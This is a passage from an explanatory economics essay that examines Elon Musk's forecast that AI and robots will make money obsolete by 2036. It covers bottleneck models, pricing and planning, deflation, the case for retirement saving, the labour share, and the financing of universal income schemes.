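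Machines could also remove the ceiling even if they were inefficient at making Z. Suppose a robot needs ten times as much machine work to produce a unit of care as to produce a unit of goods. Starting from an X of 99, output is highest when about three-quarters of the machines move into care, which raises it from 1.98 to about 12.6. With ten times as many machines, output reaches 115, so it again grows with the number of machines. A unit of care now trades for ten units of goods instead of 9,801.

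Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, proves a general version of this result. He assumes that machines can eventually do all work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless that work also grows or becomes infinitely valuable. Producing food and energy would probably qualify. He calls other work supplementary because the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests hospitality and the arts as examples. Under his assumptions, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, and output then grows as fast as computing power. People may keep some of the supplementary work.

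Wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model, because a worker still saves the computing power that a machine would need for the same job. But wages can't rise above the cost of that computing power, so they stop growing with the economy. In the care example, a carer earns the value of ten units of goods whether there are 99 units of machine work or 990. Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before, since they could always work among themselves without the machines.

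That reassurance depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce inputs. If production also needs limited land or energy, people working by themselves would have to compete with the machines for them. Restrepo thinks the danger is small, partly because AI would help to expand those supplies. Even if it didn't, he argues, the combined income from wages and land would still rise. But most of that increase could go to landlords rather than their tenants.

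His conclusion also depends on robots that can do physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes that assumption and finds that, with unlimited computing power, human labour remains necessary if there is even one essential physical task that machines can never do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, likewise find that growth explodes only when machines take over the last tasks that hold back production. They also estimate that the United States would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023 if businesses had given machines no new tasks after 1950 while the machines kept improving. The exact figure is uncertain because they asked ChatGPT to identify which tasks had moved to machines, a step they call "heroic". The estimate supports both sides of the argument. Better machines add little to growth if they keep doing the same jobs,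 but machines have kept taking on new ones for 70 years.

Care, housing and energy differ in how easily machines could do the same for them.

In care, machines can increase the supply of human attention before they replace any of it. Suppose a nurse spends three hours of an eight-hour shift talking with patients and the rest lifting, cleaning and filling in forms. If robots took over those other tasks, she could spend all eight hours with patients, which would raise Z from 1 to about 2.7 and the ceiling from 2 to 5.3. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and he doubts that many people would insist on a human instead. That seems right for diagnosing a rash, where the patient mainly wants the correct answer, but not for a daughter's weekly visit, which her mother values because the daughter chose to come.

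Housing is harder to make abundant, because people pay for land as well as the building. Katharina Knoll and two co-authors estimated in 2017 that rising land prices explained about 80% of the increase in house prices in rich countries since the Second World War. Robots could lower construction costs without lowering land prices. Taller buildings, remote work and self-driving cars in which commuters can sleep can substitute for a central location, but most of these work best where governments permit new homes.

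Energy is the clearest example of a good that isn't worth more when people make it by hand. A kettle boils the same with electricity from coal or from a solar panel. Once robots can build solar panels and power lines, energy belongs among the goods they can make abundant. It can still be short for years at a time if demand grows faster than robots can build.

### Whether people ever have enough

People in rich countries have already become much richer, so history gives some idea of how people respond to abundance. In 1930 Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. He thought people might then work a fifteen-hour week, mostly because they wanted to be useful.

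Keynes was right about growth, as output per person has since risen about four and a half times in Britain and about sixfold in the United States. But he was wrong about working hours. According to the OECD, American workers averaged about 35 hours a week over the whole of 2023, and German workers about 26. A normal British working week around 1930 was roughly 47 hours. So people took some of their gains as free time and most as income.

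Keynes divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they satisfy only by rising above them. He expected people to satisfy the absolute needs but admitted that the relative ones might have no limit. Food fits his prediction well. Americans spent nearly a quarter of their disposable income on it in 1930 and spend about 11% now, though they eat better.

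But relative needs are only part of the reason people kept working. By simple division, an American today could earn the average income of 1930 in about six hours a week. At the average wage, that comes to less than $1,000 a month, which wouldn't cover the rent on a typical flat. Some of what people had in 1930 has become much more expensive since. People now also want antibiotics, jet travel and phones with cameras, which nobody could buy in 1930.

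Trammell's argument also relies on new goods. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predicts that people will soon have all the horses, cheese and yurts they could want and will spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers because they found so many other things to buy. This counts against Imas's hope that human services will take over the economy. It also counts against the prediction that scarcity will end, since each invention gave people something new to want.

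Artificial light comes closer to Musk's prediction than almost anything else people buy. William Nordhaus estimated that a worker in 1800 had to work more than five hours to buy an amount of light that a worker in 1992 could buy with less than a second's work. Ordinary price indexes missed most of this fall in price because they tracked the prices of candles and lamps, not the price of the light they gave. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1996) calculated that the indexes overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. If statisticians made similar mistakes with other goods, those goods have already become more abundant than official figures suggest, and income per person has grown by more than the 2% a year that Jones relies on.

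People responded by using more light. The economists Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that the average person in Britain used about 6,500 times as much in 2000 as in 1800. People now have nearly all the light they want at home, and few sit in the dark to save money. They spend what they save on other things, and some drive for hours to see the stars because cheap light has made dark skies scarce.

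### The end of poverty and the end of scarcity

Poverty can end while scarcity continues, because poverty is defined by a threshold. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices, and roughly 800 million people do. Giving each of them the full $3 every day would cost at most about $880 billion a year, or less than 1% of world output. The world already produces enough to end extreme poverty, and the obstacle is getting the money to the people who need it. Abundance would make this much easier. The $30 trillion a year that Musk expects from AI without robots would cover the cost 34 times over.

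Even if the bottleneck argument is correct and total output grows slowly, living standards could rise enormously, because the sectors that machines transform may be the ones people most need (Coey 2025). In the table above, output never passes 2, but a family that lacked food and medicine when X was 1 could have plenty of both when X is 99.

For the same reason, cheap goods won't end poverty if what a poor family mainly lacks is something machines can't supply. Free bread and a free phone don't help a family much if it can't afford the rent near any job. Many European statistics also define poverty as an income below 60% of the national median. If every income rose tenfold, the same number of people would be poor by that measure.

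No level of output would end scarcity. Someone with a spacious house, a robot cook and an excellent doctor isn't poor, but if her daughter's match and her best friend's wedding are at the same time, she will still have to miss one.

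## Whether money would become obsolete

Money could become obsolete even if scarcity remains, because a queue or a lottery can ration scarce things without it. But Musk's argument that money will become obsolete assumes that scarcity ends.

He put the argument to The Economist's editor in July 2026. "You want money for goods and services, right?" he said, and asked what anyone would need it for once robots and AI supplied more than any human could possibly consume, according to Arise TV's *Elon Musk Predicts Money Will Be Irrelevant In 2036*. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

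1. People want money only for the goods and services it buys.
2. Machines will supply more goods and services than anyone can consume.
3. So money will have no use.

The first premise is nearly right, but money also buys control. According to Kommersant, Musk told Isaacson that he keeps his large stakes in SpaceX and Tesla for the votes, not as savings. Making more robots doesn't increase the amount of control available, because a company's votes always total 100%.

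The second premise could refer to goods in total or to each good separately. The conclusion follows only on the second reading, because even one scarce good requires some form of rationing. If machines in a village made unlimited bread and clothes, but a hundred families wanted its ten lakeside houses, the villagers would have more goods than they could consume and would still have to decide who got the houses.

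Fredrik NG Andersson, an economist at Lund University in Sweden, makes a similar objection. He takes Musk's idea seriously but finds the ten-year timetable much easier to question, according to *Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?* (Gudmundsson, 2026). Andersson describes money as largely an answer to scarcity, so he agrees that people would need it less if scarcity fell sharply. But somebody would still have to decide who gets a beach plot or a Van Gogh. He also expects AI to spread unevenly around the world, and law and politics to change more slowly than the technology.

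Andersson's objection shows that rationing would survive, but not that money would. If the lake houses were the only scarce thing, the village could hold a lottery every year. With hundreds of scarce things, the winners would start to swap, and swapping tends to produce money. In 1945, the economist R. A. Radford described how this happened among prisoners of war, having been one himself. The Red Cross sent the prisoners free and roughly equal parcels of food and cigarettes. Non-smokers traded their cigarettes for chocolate, and before long the prisoners were quoting most prices in cigarettes, which even non-smokers accepted. The camp was far from abundant, but the prisoners developed a currency even though their supplies were free and roughly equal.

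### What would replace each use of money

Money is easiest to do without as a means of payment. Shops stop charging for a thing when collecting the money costs more than it brings in, which is why cafés give away sugar and Wi-Fi. If a $3 loaf fell in price by 99.9%, it would cost a third of a cent, and no baker would bother with the till. Many goods could leave the money economy this way without anybody deciding to abolish money. (AI could also slow the process, since software that handles tiny payments cheaply would make it worth charging for more things.)

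For goods that stay scarce, computers could arrange swaps. Hospitals in several countries already do this with kidneys. A woman who wants to give a kidney to her husband but has the wrong blood type gives it to a stranger, whose donor gives to somebody else, until the chain supplies one for the husband. Software finds the chain, and nobody pays for an organ. A superintelligence could find far longer chains, covering houses and concert seats. But everyone in a chain has to want something on offer in that round. A family that gives up its lake house this year and doesn't yet know what it wants instead would need money, in the sense of a record of what the others owe it that it can spend later on anything.

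People save money partly because they don't know what they will need or whether anyone will provide it. A guaranteed income could replace those savings for as long as people trust the government to keep paying. Those who doubt it will still want a store of value, and if dollars no longer work as one, they will buy land, gold or shares in robot companies.

That leaves money as a unit for comparing things, and here Musk has proposed a replacement.

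### Wattage and tonnage

Musk expects AI to count in "wattage and tonnage", meaning power and mass. These units suit some purposes. An engineer planning a factory on the Moon needs to know how many tonnes to launch and how many kilowatts the site will draw, and a figure in dollars wouldn't help much. But a planner who counts in two units has to convert one into the other, and the rate of exchange is a price, even if no human ever sees it. Suppose one design for a robot arm takes 100 kilograms of metal and 500 kilowatt-hours of energy, and another takes 80 kilograms and 700 kilowatt-hours. The second saves 20 kilograms but uses 200 more kilowatt-hours, so it is better only if a kilogram is worth more than 10 kilowatt-hours.

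The usefulness of a physical quantity also changes from one hour to the next. In Germany, the wholesale price of a megawatt-hour of electricity passed €900 on one windless evening in December 2024, but it falls below zero on many sunny afternoons, when there is more electricity than people can use.

The technocracy movement of the 1930s worked out a similar idea in detail. Its members, mostly in the United States and Canada, wanted to abolish what they called the price system and have engineers run the economy. Musk's grandfather Joshua Haldeman led the movement's Canadian branch for a time. The technocrats proposed replacing dollars with energy certificates. Engineers would estimate how much energy the continent could use over a fixed period, set some aside for public purposes, and divide the rest equally among adults. To buy a good, people would use certificates for the amount of energy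 that went into making it. Each certificate would carry its owner's name and expire at the end of the period, and nobody could lend it or give it away.

If the world's current energy use were divided this way, each person would get about 20,000 kilowatt-hours a year. People would still have a budget, and shops would still show prices. The certificates would keep money as a unit of account and, in a restricted form, as a means of payment, but not as a store of value.

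Energy certificates would also ration goods badly. A house on the lake takes about as much energy to build as the same house behind the hill, so both would cost the same number of certificates, and people would queue for the one on the lake. To clear the queue, the planners would have to charge more certificates for it than the energy alone required, and the price would then reflect what people wanted.

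Feeding America, which passes donated food to food banks across the United States, has tried something close to "tonnage". It used to share out food by weight, counting a pound of potatoes the same as a pound of cereal, so a food bank could wait its turn and get more of what it already had. In 2005 it gave each food bank a budget of made-up money, called shares, to bid for food. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design the system, reported in 2017 that food banks bid many times more for a pound of cereal or pasta than for a pound of fresh vegetables. Even though Feeding America gives food away, it does this better with a currency than by weight.

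So wattage and tonnage would be a new unit of account, and a poor one unless something like prices accompanied it.

### What producers learn from prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises made a broader argument for prices in 1920. He was criticising socialism, but his argument applies to any economy without money. A planner considering a new railway has to compare it with everything else that the same steel, land and labour could make. If nobody buys or sells steel and land, they have no prices, and the planner has no common measure for the comparison. Even engineers who knew how to build the railway could not work out whether it was worth building.

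Friedrich Hayek added in 1945 that nobody has all the relevant knowledge. In his example, a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing why. A central office would need to know how each of them uses tin and which could most easily switch to something else.

Computers have weakened both arguments. The Polish economist Oskar Lange, who had debated Hayek in the 1930s, wrote in the 1960s that he could now put the planner's equations into a computer and "obtain the solution in less than a second". Computers of that time could not have handled an economy with millions of products, but the obstacle is less serious for a superintelligence, which could also gather much of Hayek's scattered knowledge through sensors in every mine and warehouse. Large companies already plan a great deal without internal prices. For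 example, warehouse robots coordinate their movements without paying each other for the right of way.

But a planner who solves the equations gets prices from them. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich discovered this when he developed linear programming, a method of finding the best use of limited resources. His solutions included a value for each resource, which economists call its shadow price, equal to the extra output that one more unit of it would allow. The 10 kilowatt-hours per kilogram in the robot arm example would be a shadow price. A superintelligent planner could therefore do without markets for steel and tin, but it would have to calculate the prices those markets would have shown.

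A planner would still have to find out what people want. Asking them works for some purposes. If villagers draw lots and then choose houses in turn, none of them gains by lying, because each takes their favorite of the houses left. But this method reveals only the order of their preferences. Suppose Ana slightly prefers the lake to the hill, while Ben would give up almost anything to live by the lake. If Ana draws the first turn, she takes the lake house. If the planner asks them to rate their desire from one to ten, both will say ten, since neither loses anything by exaggerating.

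People are more honest about how much they want something when they have to give something up for it. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 points to spend on lake houses, concert seats and other scarce goods. Ana might bid ten for a lake house and Ben sixty. Their bids reflect how much they want the house only because they can spend the points they keep on other things they want. If the points bought only lake houses, Ana would bid all 100. Points that measure how much people want things therefore have to be spendable on many goods, which makes them very like money.

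A superintelligence might instead infer what people want from their behaviour, as video apps do. This would work well for cheap goods, where a wrong guess does little harm. The same difficulty remains for scarce goods. If a woman streams a free concert, that shows she likes the music, but not whether she would give up a week at the lake to attend in person.

The planner could at least spare people from handling money. The Wharton School, a business school in Pennsylvania, has used software to assign places on its MBA courses since 2013. Students report how much they value each course. The program gives each student a budget in artificial money, searches for prices at which the seats roughly match demand, and buys each student the best timetable within that budget. An economy run like this might look moneyless to the people in it, and it is probably the nearest thing to Musk's prediction that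 would work while many goods were still scarce. But people would still have budgets, and someone would have to decide how large each one should be.

### Falling prices make money worth more

Musk's forecast of falling prices was his answer to Beddoes, who had objected that printing money causes inflation, as Kanchwala reported. Economists use a simple identity to examine such forecasts:

MV = PY

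In the equation MV = PY, M is the amount of money, V is the number of times a year that the average dollar is spent on new output, P is the price level, and Y is real output, the quantity of goods and services. The left side is everything buyers spend in a year, and the right side is everything sellers receive, so the two are equal by definition.

If robots raise output tenfold while total spending stays the same, prices must fall by 90%, and each dollar will buy ten times as much. So if Musk's forecast of deflation is right, money will become more valuable, which is hard to reconcile with his prediction that it will become obsolete.

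The table shows other combinations, all with ten times today's output.

| Amount of money | Speed of spending | Price level | What $100 buys, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Down 90% | $1,000 |
| Unchanged | Half | Down 95% | $2,000 |
| Ten times | Unchanged | Unchanged | $100 |
| Twenty times | Unchanged | Doubled | $50 |
| Ten times | Double | Doubled | $50 |

The third row supports Musk's idea that the Treasury could send people cheques. Americans hold roughly $23 trillion in cash, bank deposits and similar holdings. If output rose tenfold over ten years, or about 26% a year, the government could create another $207 trillion without raising prices, as long as money kept changing hands at the same rate. Each American would receive about $600,000 over the decade, starting at around $17,000 in the first year and reaching $138,000 in the last. If output grew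 by 2% a year, the first year's payment would be only about $1,300 each.

The size of these cheques depends on how fast output grows, not on how high it is. If growth fell back to 2% in the eleventh year, the amount of money the government could safely create would drop from $138,000 a person to about $13,000, even though the country would be richer than ever. After that, a high income for everyone would have to come from taxes or ownership of the machines.

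Musk told Beddoes that "Inflation is simply the ratio of money to goods and services." This leaves out V, the speed of spending, which can change a lot. The American money supply grew by about a quarter in 2020, but consumer prices rose by less than 2% that year because people were slow to spend the new money. Inflation reached 9% in mid-2022. V also depends on what people expect. If they believed money was about to become worthless, they would hurry to spend it, and prices would rise. So if enough people acted on Musk's forecast that money will lose its use, their spending would counteract the deflation he also forecasts.

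Whether prices fall also depends partly on policy. The Federal Reserve aims for inflation of 2% a year and can create money to get it. Central banks don't always succeed, and Japan's prices fell slightly for much of the 2000s despite interest rates near zero. Still, severe deflation would be most likely if governments ignored Musk's advice about the cheques.

Falling prices would also undermine Musk's remedy for the national debt. American federal debt is about one and a quarter times a year's output. If output rises tenfold and prices stay level, the debt shrinks to an eighth of a year's output. If prices fall by 90% instead, the dollar value of output doesn't change, and the debt remains one and a quarter times a year's output. Households with mortgages would have the same problem.

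The equation describes only average prices, and rents can rise while machine-made goods become cheaper, as 席 points out in *马斯克与《经济学人》主编谈了90分钟* (2026). If a household spends $500 a month on machine-made goods and $500 on rent, and the goods fall in price by 90% while the rent doubles, its monthly spending rises from $1,000 to $1,050 for the same goods and housing. The household would still need money for rent, even if it owned ten times as many goods.

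Sam Altman of OpenAI also expects abundance without the end of money. "I think money will still matter in ten years," he said, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia* (2026). According to Lenta.ru's *С Маском не согласились по поводу потери деньгами значимости* (2026), he hoped for real abundance and lower prices but saw many reasons to think the technology would not magically fix the unequal distribution of wealth. Lenta.ru presented this in October as a reply to Musk's remarks about power and mass, but Altman seems to have said it earlier. The article credits TMZ, and TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that he made the same points to a reporter on Capitol Hill on 30 July, so he was probably answering the 2036 forecast.

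Altman's position also dates back to at least 2021. *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) predicted that the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero, and proposed taxing companies and land, which he evidently expected to keep a price. Prices can easily fall while money still matters, and his view fits the arithmetic better than Musk's does, although he isn't a neutral judge because he runs a rival AI company and has fought Musk in court.

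### Whether to stop saving

In January 2026, Musk told people not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years' time, saying it would be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true". He later posted that saving was pointless, without including that condition. Pavithran, who quotes both statements, warns readers not to treat them as a reason to stop saving.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, echoed the advice in July, according to Raw Story's *'Delusional'* (2026), which could not find a senator who agreed. Pete Ricketts, a Republican and one of the richest senators, recommended that Americans keep using their retirement accounts. Altman replied, "I don't think that's right". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts an 'Automated Future'* reported that financial experts also urged caution, because the forecast depends as much on political choices as on technology.

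A saver can compare what each mistake would cost her without knowing who is right. Suppose she is 40, earns $60,000 a year and can save $6,000 of it each year at a return of 4% above inflation. By 65 she would have about $250,000, enough to add $16,000 a year to a $25,000 annual state pension for 25 years.

| What happens | If she saves | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares in abundance from 2036 | She gave up $6,000 a year for ten years | She loses nothing |
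| Abundance comes, but its owners keep most of it | She owns some capital | She may have neither a wage nor capital |
| Life goes on much as now | She retires on $41,000 a year | She retires on $25,000 a year |

If she saves and Musk is right, she will have missed some holidays in her forties but can have whatever she wants afterwards. Not saving would leave her poorer for the rest of her life if he is wrong. Waiting until 2036 to find out would also be expensive, because if she started at 50 she would have to save about $12,500 a year to reach the same sum, more than twice as much as if she started now.

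The comparison also shows roughly how sure she would need to be before she stopped saving. Economists often assume that a 1% rise in spending adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing whether she is rich or poor. On that assumption, and leaving out the middle row of the table, she should stop saving only if she thinks the chance of shared abundance by 2036 is above about 90%. If she counts each future year as 2% less important than the one before, the threshold falls to about 80%. Musk gave his benign scenario an 80% chance in 2024, but he set no deadline. Including the middle row strengthens the case for saving, because capital would matter most to her if machines had replaced her job and nobody had agreed to pay her.

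The forecast of falling prices also suggests that saving would still be worthwhile. If prices drop by 90%, a saver's dollars will buy ten times as much. Her savings would be pointless only if she already had everything she wanted, which would require the machines' owners or the government to have provided it.

Musk's advice has some basis in theory. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so someone who thinks abundance is fairly likely could reasonably save a little less. But the theory doesn't justify saving nothing on Musk's word, especially since he says his own mood about AI can swing between exhilaration and terror within a day.

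Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics, suggested a test of how firmly Musk believes his forecast. In July he wrote on X that if money won't matter in 2036, Musk could commit to giving his whole fortune to charity by then. The test is imperfect, because if Musk waited until 2036 and was right, the gift would be worthless to the charity too. Musk replied that he was about to do something similar. In October he promised one SpaceX share to every child in the United States, a gift worth a little over $10 billion, or about 1% of his fortune.

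## Who would receive the income, and who would pay it

Musk's gift of one SpaceX share works out at about $140 for each American child. If he divided his fortune of $1.1 trillion among the 340 million Americans, each would get a single payment of about $3,200. A high income for everyone would have to come from what the machines produce each year, so it depends on who has a claim to that output.

### Why the workers' share could shrink

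Most people get their share of national income as wages. Economists call the part that goes to workers the labour share, and in rich countries it has usually been around 60% or a little more. The owners of machines, buildings and land get the rest.

Suppose a country produces $100 billion a month and pays $60 billion of it to workers. Machines then triple output to $300 billion, but they take over so much work that labour's share falls to 10%. Workers now get $30 billion, half of what they had, even though the economy produces three times as much. With labour's share at 10%, output would have to grow sixfold from its original level to bring their pay back to where it started.

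Earlier machines didn't have this effect because they needed people to run them. Adding forklifts, for example, makes drivers more valuable, because extra forklifts are worth little without extra drivers. Robots need no drivers, so Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect the owners' share of income to rise toward 100%.

Which owners gain depends on what is scarce. If any company can buy good robots, competition pushes prices down and customers get most of the benefit. If one company makes the only good robot, it can charge nearly as much as the workers used to cost. And if robots are plentiful but electricity isn't, much of the money goes to whoever owns the power stations.

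Many people own none of these things. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. The poorer half of the country has about half of its wealth in housing, and an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making robots. Some of the fastest-growing companies are also closed to small investors. Trammell and Patel gave xAI as an example, but it is now part of SpaceX, whose shares anyone can buy.

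They measure the resulting inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and they think full automation could raise it to about 0.95. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

### How far the share would fall

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that labour's share of income will fall, but not that it will reach zero. It would reach zero only if people were useless at every task, or if machines kept earning enough to attract new investment however many there were. Shortages of land or energy could prevent machines from earning that much. Technical progress could also limit investment, because a robot that is obsolete in two years has to earn back its price in that time, so investors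 stop buying sooner.

If the labour share in the country above stopped falling at 30% when output tripled, workers would get $90 billion a month, 50% more than before, though the owners' income would grow faster.

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. Albrecht objects that the tax would hurt workers while they still have jobs. Savers want a return of perhaps 3 to 5% after tax. If the tax takes half the return, they will fund only machines that earn at least 6 to 10% before tax, so companies build fewer machines and each worker produces less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, points out that the government could give workers the revenue. Albrecht is probably right about wages, but a worker who loses $2,000 in pay and receives a $5,000 cheque is $3,000 better off.

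Zvi thinks the debate assumes too much, above all that people will still control the machines and that the law will still protect their property. But if those assumptions hold, he expects a very small tax to be enough. If world output grew a hundredfold, a 1% tax on it would raise $120 trillion a year, or about $15,000 per person, which is the world's average income today.

### Musk's two answers

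Musk answers in part that prices will fall for everybody. When people on X asked how everyone could afford a penthouse, he replied that everyone could have one "if they want", because output would be several orders of magnitude higher, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*.

Lower prices would make some people rich without any new law. Retired Americans receive an average of around $2,000 a month from Social Security, the state pension. The government raises the pension when prices rise but doesn't cut it when they fall, so a retiree could live very well if most goods became 90% cheaper. A 22-year-old who can't find a first job wouldn't have that income. Zvi objects to trusting markets alone because someone with no wage and no capital can't pay even very low prices. Charities or town councils could feed people at almost no cost,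 but that would still be redistribution. Pensions would also be at risk if AI replaced most workers, because a tax on wages pays for most of Social Security.

Musk also proposes sending people money. On 17 April 2026 he wrote on X that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was the best response to unemployment caused by AI (The Washington Times, 2026). He proposed direct payments from the Treasury again in June, according to *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026). He wants the government to pay for them by issuing money, which avoids inflation only while output is growing very fast.

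Musk has not said how large the cheques would be, and it is unclear who would get them. The Washington Times took the April post to mean payments to people who lose their jobs to AI, but the word "universal" suggests payments to everyone. If only the jobless qualified, anyone whose job paid less than the cheque would be better off quitting. Musk has said little about taxes, beyond telling The Economist that a high income might require large-scale redistribution. Fortune noted the same lack of detail in February, after he promised "abundance for all" at Davos.

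### What $100,000 each would cost

The United States produced about $31 trillion of goods and services in 2025. Paying each of its 340 million people $100,000 a year would cost $34 trillion, more than the country's output.

A government could more realistically pay out 30% of output. That would finance about $27,000 a person today, and $100,000 a person once the economy was 3.7 times as large. The table shows how many years that growth would take at different rates, after inflation and with no change in population.

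| Payment per person | Cost now | Output needed, compared with 2025 | Years at 3% growth | Years at 10% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $4 trillion | Already enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $50,000 | $17 trillion | 1.8 times | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| $100,000 | $34 trillion | 3.7 times | 44 | 14 | 5 |
| $200,000 | $68 trillion | 7.3 times | 67 | 21 | 8 |

To pay everyone $100,000 by 2036, the economy would have to grow about 14% a year, starting now. That is slower than the explosive growth in some formal models, but no large country has sustained that rate for a decade. At 3% growth, somebody born today could still receive the money in middle age.

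The target is also generous, since a family of four would get $400,000. If only adults qualified, the economy would need to be 2.9 times as large, which would take 35 years at 3% annual growth.

Raising the 30% of output needed for the payment may be harder. American governments at all levels now collect about 25% of output in taxes. Adding the payment without cutting other spending would bring the total to about 55%, well above the roughly 45% that Denmark collects. Replacing Social Security with the payment would save only about 5% of output.

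### Countries without an AI industry

Musk has promised better medical care for everyone in the world, and he describes the high income he predicts as universal. World output would have to be 23 times as large as it is now for 30% of it to provide all 8.2 billion people with $100,000 a year. That would take 12 years at 30% annual growth and more than a century at 3%.

Most of the robots and data centres might be in a few countries, and there is no world government to tax them. For about 75 years poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because companies could bring modern equipment to places with cheap labour. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once robots can do the work. Bangladesh, for example, earns most of its export income from clothing, and a factory run by robots would have no particular reason to be there. Some poor countries could sell minerals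 or sunny land instead, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of them.

Such countries would still benefit from cheap imports, free software and good medical advice, but many would rely on gifts for an income. Rich countries gave about a third of 1% of their national income in foreign aid in 2024. In 2025 Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, known as DOGE, helped to shut down USAID, the main American aid agency.

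### Taxing the machines' output

Governments would have to find new things to tax, because they now depend heavily on wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise:

R/Y = s / (1 + εs)

R is revenue, Y is national output and s is the labour share. The elasticity ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5 and the labour share is 60%, a wage tax can raise at most 46% of output. At a labour share of 30%, the maximum is 26%, roughly what all American taxes raise today. Raising that much would require a tax rate of 87%. At a labour share of 10%, the maximum is less than 10% of output.

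Korinek and Lockwood would therefore move to taxing what people spend. A sales tax of about 37.5% on all consumption could replace every existing American tax. People who live off their shares would pay it, as well as people who work, and it wouldn't discourage saving, because people would pay the same rate whenever they spent their money. Even a flat rate redistributes income if the government hands out the proceeds equally. Somebody who buys $1 million of goods pays $375,000 and somebody who buys $20,000 pays $7,500, but both get the same cheque. By the same calculation, adding a payment of 30% of output would raise the rate to about 83%, and a lot of people would then try to evade the tax.

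A sales tax could also stop raising much money if AI systems eventually direct most of the economy and spend its output on more chips and robots, because people would consume little of that output and the tax would miss the rest. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) repeats this warning. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital directly, at a rate high enough for people to benefit from the capital but low enough for it to keep growing. In a simple version of their model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year.

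They are less keen on taxing robots early on. They would rather tax the cleaning or nursing that a household buys from a robot, because a tax on a factory's robots discourages companies from building them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the proposals, mentions sceptics who doubt that a robot tax can be defined or administered. Definition is difficult because ordinary machines such as dishwashers also do jobs that people used to do. But *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start thinking of switching to manual jobs.

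A country that raises its tax on capital can also lose investment to other countries. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, who puts all her new investment in one after the other raises its tax. Her capital in the low-tax country would take about a decade to double if capital earned 5% a year, but only one year if it earned 100%. Higher returns from robots would therefore let their owners shift capital away from a tax faster, unless governments agreed on a common rate.

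### Owning the machines

Instead of taxing the owners of AI and robots, a government could give everyone a share in them. Alaska has done something similar with oil on a small scale since 1982. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and pays each resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000.

Korinek and Lockwood like such funds because they work as insurance. The shares pay a lot if AI takes over most work and wages and wage taxes disappear, and they pay little if AI disappoints and people still have their wages. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, and "Universal Basic Capital", which would give each person a direct stake in AI companies. It is easy for a company to promise profits it doesn't have yet, so a fund that already holds the shares is safer.

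The fund would have to be huge. Norway's oil fund holds about $2 trillion for 5.6 million people, and the government aims to spend no more than about 3% of it a year, or about $11,000 a person. To pay every American $100,000 a year at the same rate, a fund would need about $1,100 trillion, roughly six times everything American households own. If robots earned enough for the fund to safely pay out 20% a year, $170 trillion would be enough.

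A government can obtain shares without buying them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* cites a proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for AI companies to pay a tax in shares. In 2021, Sam Altman similarly suggested that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value every year.

*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) describes the schemes that several heads of AI companies were calling for by 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, many people will probably need long-term income support, and that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could finance it. Altman said in May that he no longer thought fixed cash payments were enough. He now prefers a public wealth fund, or "universal basic compute", in which each person gets a share of computing power to use or sell. Both men would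 be giving up some of their own companies' future profits, which makes the proposals more credible, but neither has to give up anything until a parliament legislates.

In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna proposed taxing billionaires' wealth at 5% a year and using some of the money for payments of $3,000 to most Americans. The tax would raise about $55 billion a year from Musk's fortune, or $160 per American. Payments of this size are much closer to a basic income than to a high one. Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, suggested some kind of basic income for people in industries that AI wipes out.

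### Keeping people in work

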